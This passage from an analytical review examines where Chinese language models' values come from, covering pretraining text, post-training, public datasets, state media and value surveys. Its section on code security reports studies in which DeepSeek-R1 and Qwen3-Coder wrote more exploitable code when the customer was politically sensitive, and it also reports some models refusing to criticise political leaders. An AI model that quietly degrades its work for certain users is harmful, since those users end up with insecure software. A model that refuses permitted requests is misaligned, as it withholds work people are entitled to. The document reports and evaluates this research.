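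Preferences from pretraining can thus survive later training, but shared text does not guarantee shared values. Google and Meta are both American companies with access to the same web, but their models differed. Reward models built on Qwen leaned even further towards relationships than those built on Gemma, and training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap.

Changing the mix of languages in the training text has also had less effect than one would expect if text were decisive. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed models on a standard map of world cultures. AceGPT, a model adapted to Arabic, did not move towards Arab values, and three Qwen2.5 models trained heavily on Chinese text were still in the map's individualistic half. The paper attributes these results to the test, which is ten questions in English. If so, the test is weak evidence for either side.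 *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that Swedish and Japanese projects to pretrain a model for one national culture also had limited results.

### Training for harmlessness

In 2021, American researchers published the idea that an assistant should be "helpful, honest and harmless", which is now a standard principle of post-training. DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness in the last round of R1's training. Haslett and colleagues argue that such training alone could make a model look American on the moral questionnaire they used. Six of its 36 statements measure Care, the concern to avoid hurting others physically or emotionally. American respondents and the models rated Care above every other moral dimension, while Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. A Chinese developer who trains a model to avoid harm would therefore move it towards the American pattern without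 intending to.

Haslett and colleagues' figures also limit how much harmlessness training can explain. When they left out the Care statements, the models' greater similarity to Americans shrank by about a third (0.056 out of 0.175 on their scale), so most of the gap would remain even if harmlessness training accounted for all of the models' high Care ratings. They concede that it may not explain the models' tolerance of homosexuality and casual sex, which they measured with a different survey. A model that learns to treat smacking a child as harmful has also learned a contested moral view along with the general principle of avoiding harm.

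Haslett and colleagues tested only finished models, so they did not observe harmlessness training raising Care. Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model's other training. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues warn that training a model to express one value can change others. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers started with a Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from synthetic documents. Further training on helpfulness weakened that compassion, whereas training on computer code preserved it. The result held for two helpfulness datasets and two training methods. Helpfulness training and harmlessness training may therefore have opposite effects on a model's Care score.

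### Public datasets written by American models

A Chinese developer can train on an American model's answers without opening an account with an American company. Alpaca, a free dataset from Stanford, contains about 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 written by people. WildChat contains about a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of answers with judgements about which is more helpful or harmless. Such datasets could have spread the response patterns of American models, and the preferences of people hired by American companies, to any developer.

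Alpaca makes the two views harder to separate. Fine-tuning on it is a form of distillation, but it requires none of the fake accounts that Anthropic describes. For any developer who used Alpaca, the strict claim that American models' answers played no part is false, but Alpaca is consistent with the looser claim that Chinese companies did not need to collect such answers themselves. Alpaca came out in March 2023, so data of this kind might also explain that year's American-leaning models, if their developers used it.

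### Which stage of training changes a model's values

Researchers can find out when a model acquires its values by saving copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and asking each one the same questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 in *Value Drifts* (2025). They fine-tuned the base models on WildChat or Alpaca, then asked the checkpoints 550 questions on eleven subjects, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the subject.

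Supervised fine-tuning changed the models quickly. On WildChat, the smallest Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9 percent of training. On Alpaca, the same model's neutrality barely changed, but it became 15 points more likely to support immigration. The Qwen model showed the same general pattern. These differences matched the data, as 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral conversations, 62 percent were refusals. The researchers trace this habit to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose reluctance to take sides passed to Llama and Qwen through the public dataset.

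Training on preferences, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually had less effect. On one popular dataset, no stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points, although one method raised support for climate action by 27. The researchers found that the two answers in a pair usually differed in style rather than opinion. They then had a Qwen model write 9,453 pairs with opposing opinions and repeated the training. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed, in percentage points, when supportive answers were marked as the better ones. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model and a penalty for diverging from the starting model, while DPO trains directly on the pairs.

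| Subject | Llama 3 (3B), PPO | Llama 3 (3B), DPO | Qwen 3 (4B), PPO | Qwen 3 (4B), DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −1 | +84 | 0 | +85 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights | +4 | +42 | −2 | +32 |
| Immigration | 0 | +53 | −4 | +56 |

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the fine-tuning data directly. They used 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree, and trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models on eleven mixtures, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers. They scored each model by

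A = n_D / (n_D + n_R),

where n_D and n_R are the numbers of its answers that match the Democratic and the Republican majority. Supervised fine-tuning alone could take the same Llama base model anywhere from 0.00 to 0.99. The models also exaggerated the imbalance in the data: when more than half of the examples were Democratic, A was higher still. On questions outside the training data they moved the same way, but less. A Chinese developer whose examples lean only mildly towards American opinions could thus end up with a model that leans strongly. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so it may be weaker in R1.

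Reinforcement learning for mathematics and code probably contributes little to these values. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) found that safety-related values in Olmo 3, a model with public training data, rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. The longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, adds that the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers a program could check, hardly changed the ranking of values. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together.

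Comparisons of base models with finished assistants also point to post-training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that post-training shifts newer models more, by up to 8.2 on the study's own scale for Qwen 3, compared with at most 3.5 for Qwen 2.5. Earlier work described in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most chat models lean left politically, while their base versions are comparatively neutral.

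Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern in attitudes to countries. They described disputes between two countries to seven pairs of base and chat models and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The Qwen 2.5 base model was neutral towards China, but the chat version favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. The models from all three Western companies became less favourable to China during post-training, and so did Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Bladon and Bent caution that a base model may hold preferences that a multiple-choice test does not reveal. Attitudes to foreign governments may also have a different source from attitudes to divorce.

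These studies weaken the idea that English web text alone produces these values. Pretraining gives a model tendencies, but the example answers used in fine-tuning largely determine which opinions it expresses. This fits both views, because those answers could come from a public dataset, the developer's own staff or an American model.

### Commercial reasons

Chinese companies may also have chosen these values deliberately because they sell their models abroad. A Korean retailer or a German bank wants a customer-service model that its customers find polite and tolerant, and would drop one that lectured a divorced woman about her duties. Haslett and colleagues say deliberate choice is possible but think standard training methods and available data are the more likely cause.

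Commercial interest better explains why companies would keep such values than how their models first acquired them. Removing the values need not be expensive. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the preferred answers in their 9,453 pairs, DPO made the Qwen model 33 points more likely to oppose gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, and the Llama model 61 points. Alibaba could easily afford training on that scale. If it has not tried to make Qwen more conservative about family life, it may see no profit in doing so, or it may have no objection to Qwen's current values.

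### Predictions that differ from those of the copying view

The two explanations differ most clearly on what to expect from a model trained without any American assistant's answers. If copying is the main cause, the model should lean towards American values much less, whereas shared text and methods should produce the lean anyway. A fair test would need fine-tuning examples written by people and pretraining text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because later web pages contain chatbot answers. If the writers were Chinese and had a general instruction to avoid harm, the test would show whether the text and the method are enough without American judgement.

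If Kimi acquired its values from Claude, it should share Claude's peculiarities and resemble Claude more than GPT or Gemini. If its values came from shared text and training methods instead, there is no reason to expect it to especially resemble one company's assistant.

Finally, more distillation should make a model's values more American only if those values come from copying. Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's answers. If shared text and methods are the cause, these models' general values should be about as American as those of earlier Qwen models. If copying is the cause, their values should be noticeably closer to Claude's, unless Alibaba was already copying American models on a similar scale.

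## The view that state influence goes deeper than refused questions

The copying view and the shared-text view both explain general assistant values. In both, political censorship is a separate feature that a Chinese developer adds to an otherwise ordinary assistant. A third view is that the two aren't separate, because the Chinese state also affects what a model presents as fact, whose account of a dispute it starts from, and how well it does work unrelated to politics, so the influence reaches even users who never see a refusal.

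Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency argues in *Guided Intelligence* that state influence goes deeper than refused questions. It distinguishes simple censorship from the "guidance" of public opinion, the Communist Party's policy of steering what people think through the content they see. In its tests, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this guidance. But a slanted answer does not show whether the model's original developer trained it to answer that way or the model learned the slant from its training text.

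### False and slanted answers

In October 2026, the CBS News article *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported new research on Qwen. According to the article, the model did not acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests, had "no memory of Tiananmen Square", and did not tolerate Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear that Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi Jinping. Users who are refused an answer at least know to look elsewhere, but those who don't know the history get no such warning when an account of Hong Kong in 2019 omits the violence.

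The same month, Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models for business customers, published results on politically sensitive questions from a 500-question test it had written. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that 89.8 percent of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's answers were censored or followed the party line. Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's model for programmers, scored 46.6 percent on the same test, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Both figures combine refusals with slanted answers, so they do not show how common the slanted ones are.

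The CEIAS experiment on 37 countries and territories measured slant more directly by scoring how far each answer shifted from the country in the question to China. It flagged 551 answers, about 68 percent of which abandoned the original question completely. The question's topic triggered the shift, regardless of the country's relations with China. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 recited official Chinese positions when asked about human rights in Estonia. CEIAS also cites a 2025 study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. In these cases, the models seem to have learned a response to certain subjects and applied it far more widely than any regulator needed.

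The slant varies among Chinese models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and referred to documentation by the United Nations and others. Its developer, Zhipu, is subject to the same law as Alibaba, so the law alone does not determine how far the slant spreads. But the use of English may have contributed to this answer. In CEIAS's test of the earlier GLM-5 on the ten most sensitive topics, 8 percent of answers in English contained substantial official messaging, compared with 62 percent in Mandarin.

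### State media in the training text

The difference between languages suggests that some of the slant comes from pretraining, since a model that answers in Chinese probably draws more on Chinese text. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a set of six linked studies published in Nature. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, many of them in commercial papers that readers might take for independent. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

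They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a free training dataset made from Common Crawl. Its Chinese portion has about 189 million documents. The researchers split every document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the sequences. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of two documents is

s = k / √(m · n),

where m and n are the numbers of sequences in each document and k is the number they share. The researchers counted a match when s was at least 0.2. Two articles of 100 sequences each would need to share 20. A web page that reprinted one of those articles in full would still match if the whole page, with its menus and advertisements, ran to 2,500 sequences.

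More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28 to 23.98 percent depending on the keyword. The share among documents about football or the weather was close to the overall rate. A considerable part of the Chinese text from which a model learns about the party congress therefore comes from the party.

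Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. A developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of the state's wording, because other websites had reproduced it. The 1.64 percent figure is also probably an underestimate, since the two collections cover only part of what the state scripts or controls.

State media can make up a larger share of the text in small languages because less other text exists in them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of Uyghur web data.

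OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested indirectly whether the companies' models were trained on text from Chinese state-coordinated media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such media and checked whether the models could supply the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The study's tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of its authors, has since repeated this test and found that newer models complete the phrases substantially more often.

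State media probably makes up a larger share of the political text in Chinese developers' training data than in CulturaX. If developers screen their data as the official standard requires, they remove criticism of the government and keep the official articles.

### Further training on state-scripted news

To test whether state media in training data changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents to make three versions. One was trained on news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about the same topics and dates, and the third on a random sample of the Chinese web that excluded both kinds of news. Each version then received ordinary post-training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in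 Chinese and recorded how often its answer was more favourable to the government than that of Llama 2 without the extra training. A result of 50 percent would mean no difference.

The result was almost 80 percent after only 6,400 scripted articles. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The random web sample contained no matched state media, so part of the effect came from Chinese text in general. Some of that text may reflect censorship of other opinions, and some may reflect what Chinese people think of their country.

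The 80 percent figure measures how often answers moved towards the government, not how far. One example suggests the movement could be large. After training each version on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on the random web sample answered yes, as Llama 2 had without the extra training. The version trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy".

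English-language post-training had not removed the slant. This is consistent with evidence from reward models that some preferences from pretraining survive later training. The slant was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese. It also appeared in English.

The experiment probably exaggerates the articles' effect in ordinary pretraining. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on them in one block shortly before post-training, and the model's training data included little other Chinese text. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are scattered among trillions of tokens. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot know how closely their procedure resembles a company's, though they got the same result with Llama 3.1.

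### The same slant in American models

If state media affects models through the web, it should affect American models as well. Waight and colleagues asked GPT and Claude models the same questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and the political system in Chinese and English, and a language model judged which answer was more favourable to China. It chose the Chinese-language answer 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Nine research assistants, who compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing the original language, chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the party produced the same pattern.

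The researchers found a similar pattern in other countries. They compared answers in English with answers in the local language for 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of that language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language tended to favour its government relative to those in English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, but it makes an explanation specific to China less likely.

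These results support the view that state influence goes deeper than refusals. Anthropic presumably did not train Claude to favor the Chinese Communist Party, so if state media caused the slant, the developer did not choose it.

The same results weaken the idea that the slant is peculiar to Chinese models or shows what their developers intended. A Qwen answer in Chinese that praises the party congress could have the same source as a similar answer from GPT-4o, because state media on the open web is available to developers in both California and Hangzhou. In this respect, the deeper-influence view extends the shared-text view by adding that the Chinese state wrote some of the shared text.

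But shared text does not explain why Chinese models are so much more restricted than American ones. Every model that Pan and Xu tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and other models was larger than the gap between languages. In the CEIAS results, official messaging appeared in 24 percent of English answers on the ten most sensitive topics, compared with 59 percent of Mandarin ones. For Kimi K2.5, the English figure was 41 percent. China's state newspapers also publish in English, but they are a small part of what has been written in English about Estonia or Australia. Qwen 3.5 barely differed between languages, at about 14 percent in both, which is hard to attribute to Chinese text alone. CEIAS did not test any American models, so it offers no direct comparison with them.

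American models also refuse some political requests. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models from six developers, including DeepSeek, to write criticism of political leaders. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused the five about Xi, once explaining that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid this behaviour. A refusal to criticise Xi therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's developer was following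 Chinese law.

### Security flaws in unrelated code

The most surprising evidence for deeper influence comes from tests of whether Chinese models write worse code for politically sensitive customers than for others. Three companies have run such tests. The security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) in November 2025. The consulting firm Booz Allen followed with *What's in America's Code?* (2026), based on tests in May 2026, and Luria described Hirundo's test in October. All three kept the programming task the same and changed only the description of the customer or user in the model's standing instructions.

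| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek-R1, one R1-Distill model and several others | Four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Programming tasks | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Comparison case | No customer named: 19% of programs vulnerable | No customer named | Chinese defence contractor: 59% of apps exploitable |
| Largest or main result | Industrial control system in Tibet: 27.2% vulnerable | US federal agency: Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score 130% higher | US defence contractor: 70% of apps exploitable |
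| How flaws were found | A language model rated the code | Several scoring methods | Ready-made attacks on the running apps |

CrowdStrike ran R1's weights directly, without DeepSeek's filters. It combined customer types with places and groups to make 121 wordings, and tried each five times on every task. A model rated the code, and its ratings of whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91 percent of the 85 answers that both examined. CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19 to 27.2 percent as almost 50 percent, but the increase is 43 percent.

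That rise may be partly due to chance. Each wording produced at most 250 programs, so the difference amounts to about 20 of them. By a rough calculation, one or two of the 121 wordings would do that badly by chance even if wording made no difference. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and those particular names would be unlikely to stand out by chance. More importantly, CrowdStrike reports the Western models' results only for instructions without political wording, so readers cannot tell whether the word "Tibet" would also have worsened their code.

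CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community, with accounts for members and a panel for administrators. R1 built a working site that never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' panel. The site had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, while the flaws in a comparable site for a football fan club were much milder. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail.

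Booz Allen did include an American model, Claude, whose vulnerability score fell by 18 percent when the customer was a US federal agency. The scores of three Chinese models rose by 5, 20 and 130 percent, and Kimi K2.5's did not change. However, because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, and the programs a model agrees to write may not be typical of those it was asked for. The firm also says the Chinese models refused every task aimed at China while accepting the same task aimed at Russia. This contradicts its own chart, where the highest average refusal rate for the China-related tasks is 80 percent.

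Hirundo's measure of failure is the most convincing because it counted an app as exploitable only if an attack on it worked. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build a service for storing private text 190 times for each named customer. In nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group, any logged-in user could read everyone else's text, compared with about a third for neutral customers. Even with an instruction to write secure code, 74 percent of apps for the US contractor were exploitable, compared with 59 percent for neutral customers. According to anoni.net, Hirundo's statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for any of the three gaps, but Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Qwen3-Coder treats American customers in general.

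Luria claims that Hirundo was the first to show that the flaw is in a model's weights, and cites a modified version in which these gaps disappeared, but CrowdStrike had already observed such a flaw in unfiltered weights. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent, and Hirundo says its study cannot determine whether anyone introduced the flaw on purpose.

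All three companies also profit from concern about AI security. CrowdStrike sells security software, Booz Allen promotes its ability to test foreign models and urges a ban on government use of Chinese ones, and Hirundo sells the kind of modifications it recommends. By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's results and no response from the Qwen team.

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. If R1 learned to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad, their names might make it behave worse in general, including when it writes software. Researchers have observed this effect in other models and call it emergent misalignment. The explanation fits a group that Chinese censors treat as hostile better than it fits an American defence contractor, which the content rules do not mention. The association could also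 have come from pretraining, if the model read many hostile articles about a group.

CrowdStrike found the same pattern in the R1-Distill model made from Llama, which Meta had pretrained, and it was often stronger than in R1. This is evidence against pretraining on Chinese text as the only cause. Researchers could locate the source by giving the same tasks to a base model and to the assistant made from it. If only the assistant wrote worse code for a Uyghur group, post-training would be responsible. None of the three companies reported such a comparison.

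## Do the models' general values really match American ones?

The claim that Chinese models have American values on non-political questions rests largely on a December 2025 study by Haslett and colleagues. They gave two moral questionnaires to twenty models and compared the answers with those of several thousand Chinese and American people. Every model answered more like the Americans. Other researchers have mostly found the same result, but some have found Chinese models that answer more like Chinese people, and several have questioned whether such questionnaires measure a model's values at all.

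### The twenty-model survey

Ten of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The other ten were Chinese and included DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Ernie 4.5 and two versions of Qwen.

The first questionnaire was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 (MFQ-2). It has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each describes them. The statements cover six dimensions, with six statements for each: Care, Equality, Proportionality (reward according to merit), Loyalty to one's group, respect for Authority, and Purity of body and spirit. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey that began in 1981. Respondents rate acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

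The human answers came from earlier research. The MFQ-2 data covered 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents, and the World Values Survey data covered 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. Haslett and colleagues had each model answer in English and in Chinese, with instructions that assigned it a Chinese nationality, an American one or none. They repeated every combination twenty times and averaged the ratings.

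Some people give high ratings to everything, and so do some models. To remove this habit, the researchers normalised each respondent's ratings by subtracting that respondent's average and dividing by the standard deviation. They then measured how similar a person's normalised ratings u were to a model's normalised ratings v with the cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σᵢ uᵢ² · √Σᵢ vᵢ²),

where i runs over the questions. The result lies between −1 and 1, and for ratings normalised in this way it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. Suppose a woman rates divorce 8, casual sex 5 and beating a child 2, while a model rates them 4, 3 and 2. The model is much stricter about divorce, but after normalisation the two sets of ratings are identical and the similarity is 1. The study therefore compares moral priorities, and a model could disapprove of nearly everything and still count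 as American.

### The size of the tilt

Haslett and colleagues estimated the tilt with a regression, which predicts the similarity S of a respondent and a model from where each comes from:

S = b₀ + b₁N + b₂M + b₃NM.

N is +0.5 for a Chinese respondent and −0.5 for an American one. M is +0.5 for a model made in China and −0.5 for one made in the United States. On the World Values Survey questions, b₁ was −0.30 and b₃, the interaction, was 0.03. The tilt towards Americans is the similarity to an American respondent minus the similarity to a Chinese one:

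S(N = −0.5) − S(N = +0.5) = −b₁ − b₃M = 0.30 − 0.03M.

The tilt was 0.30 − 0.015 = 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.30 + 0.015 = 0.315 for American models. Being made in China reduced it by about a tenth. The interaction would have had to be 0.60, twenty times as large, to remove the tilt. On the MFQ-2 the tilt was 0.175, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models. These figures are for models that were not assigned a nationality, and they compare Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese, so English questions did not cause the tilt.

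The difference between 0.285 and 0.315 is statistically significant, but that means little because the comparison involves only 15 models. Pairing every respondent with every model gives about 77,000 pairs on the World Values Survey, enough to make even tiny differences significant. A different choice of models could easily shrink or reverse a difference of 0.03, though it could hardly reverse a tilt of 0.3 that every model shares.

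Models can also lean towards American values without matching them closely. Averaged over languages and assigned nationalities, the similarity between a model and an individual respondent was 0.43 on the World Values Survey and 0.21 on the MFQ-2. If the gap between similarity to Americans and to Chinese people is 0.30, centred on 0.43, a model's ratings correlate at about 0.58 with a typical American's and 0.28 with a typical Chinese person's.

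The MFQ-2 result has a further weakness. The average of the Chinese respondents' own ratings was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Perhaps the Chinese respondents disagreed more with one another, which would lower their similarity to any profile, human or machine. This cannot fully explain the result, because all twenty models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did, but some of the 0.175 may have nothing to do with the models. The World Values Survey half of the study is better evidence, because there the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, as one would expect.

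### The questions behind it

To find out where the tilt came from, Haslett and colleagues removed parts of each questionnaire and recalculated the similarities. On the MFQ-2, only Care contributed to the tilt, and removing it cut the tilt by about a third. Without Authority and Loyalty, the models looked more American, so their answers about obedience and group loyalty were somewhat closer to Chinese opinion than the overall result suggests.

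Six of the 19 World Values Survey questions contributed. The starting tilt in this analysis was 0.278.

| Act | Chinese respondents, compared with Americans | Fall in the tilt when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Find it less justifiable | 0.028 |
| Corporal punishment | Find it more justifiable | 0.025 |
| Casual sex | Find it less justifiable | 0.019 |
| Taking government benefits illicitly | Find it more justifiable | 0.018 |
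| Abortion | Find it less justifiable | 0.008 |
| Divorce | Find it less justifiable | 0.007 |

No single question accounts for more than a tenth of the tilt. Most of the six questions concern sex and family life, and on those the models gave the more liberal answer. Chinese models rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than American models did.

"American" may be too specific a name for this pattern, and "Western and liberal" fits the evidence at least as well. Haslett and colleagues compared the models only with Americans and Chinese people, and a model that answered like a typical Dutch person would presumably also have come out closer to the Americans. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* mapped world cultures using survey data from 88 countries. The largest of its three Qwen2.5 models landed near GPT-4o on that map, but the two smaller ones gave far more secular answers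 than any other model tested.

### Changing the language or the nationality

Asking a model questions in Chinese, or telling it that it is Chinese, moved its answers toward those of Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey, similarity was 0.042 higher when the language of the questions matched the respondent's nationality, and 0.038 higher when the model's assigned nationality did. Switching from English to Chinese raises a model's similarity to Chinese respondents and lowers its similarity to Americans, so the gap between the two narrows by twice 0.042, or about 0.08. If the gap averages 0.30, it would be roughly 0.38 for a model told in English that it is American, and 0.22 for one told in Chinese that it is Chinese. Haslett and colleagues call the effect slight. By this arithmetic, the two changes together shrink the gap by about two-fifths, though every group of models remains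 closer to Americans.

DeepSeek's models were harder to move in a study by Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They used a 24-question survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Six models each took it in six set-ups, formed by combining two languages with an American, a Chinese or no assigned nationality. A model's distance from a country is the sum of the gaps between their scores:

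D = Σ |m_d − c_d|, over the six dimensions d,

where m_d is the model's score and c_d the country's. For DeepSeek-V3 in English, the gaps to the United States were 7.5, 4.5, 29.5, 11.5, 3 and 12.5, which add up to 68.5. The gaps to China added up to 298.5. The two countries are themselves 236 points apart, so DeepSeek-V3 was further from China than the United States is. The table gives the distances for models with no assigned nationality.

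| Model | English: to US | English: to China | Chinese: to US | Chinese: to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 298.5 | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 245.25 | 145.25 | 195.75 |
| GPT-4 | 191.75 | 127.75 | 185.25 | 227.75 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 215.5 | 136.5 | 186 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 240 | 182.75 | 89.25 |
| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 222.75 | 98.5 | 213 |

A developer's country was a poor guide to its model's answers. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six set-ups. V3 came closest of all, at a distance of 63.25, when its instructions said in Chinese that it was an average person from China. GPT-4.1, an American model, came within 89.25 of China when questioned in Chinese, much closer than either DeepSeek model did. GPT-5 was closer to China than to the United States whenever it was assigned a Chinese nationality.

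The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact distances. To get answers, Luther and Brown asked the models about "the average person" instead of about themselves, so a model may have been reporting what it had read about people in general. They also adjusted each dimension so that their six models' results fell around the middle of a 0–100 scale, which means that testing different models would have changed DeepSeek's distance from both countries. V3 scored exactly 57.5 for avoiding uncertainty in all six set-ups, which looks more like a stock answer than an attitude.

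### Chinese models that answered like Chinese people

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) used the same six dimensions and reached the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the culture of the country that made them. The researchers took 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 to argue both sides of each and then agree or disagree. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree, which the researchers interpret as Chinese acceptance of hierarchy. On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as the two countries.

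That agreement is weaker than it looks. Negru and colleagues included only the statements on which the two pairs of models had disagreed, which exaggerates the difference between the pairs. When they used every statement and looked at each model separately, DeepSeek-R1 no longer fit the pattern. It was about as opposed to hierarchy as the American models and the most indulgent of the four, whereas Chinese respondents score high on hierarchy and low on indulgence. Asking R1 in Chinese made it more opposed to hierarchy.

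Negru and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 matched Chinese culture on every dimension, but their figures support this better for some dimensions than others. On a scale from −2 to 2, Qwen scored −0.70 for indulgence when questioned in Chinese, well below Llama's 0.02 in English. For individualism, it scored 0.13, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 0.15.

Qwen 2.5 is still a problem for a simple account of American values, because Haslett and colleagues found that the same 72-billion-parameter version leaned American. The difference must therefore come from the tests. Haslett and colleagues asked for a single number, mostly about private conduct. The Kialo statements mainly concern public policy, and the models reasoned before answering there. Both results could be right if Qwen is liberal about casual sex but closer to Chinese opinion on how to run a society. Training for political censorship might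 contribute to the second result, since some of the Kialo statements are close to politics. With only two models per country, this explanation is little more than a guess.

DeepSeek-R1 also differed from American models in a smaller study, *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025). Segerer used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they resemble each of 40 people described in a sentence or two. R1 rated itself less like people who seek power or achievement than ChatGPT and Gemini did, as might be expected of a model with collectivist values. Segerer had also predicted that R1 would rate itself more like people who value kindness and concern for others, but it did not. R1's explanations suggest that the first result may reflect how DeepSeek and Google teach their assistants to talk about themselves, because R1 described itself as an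 AI with no ambitions or wish to impress anyone, while Gemini described its usefulness to users as a form of success.

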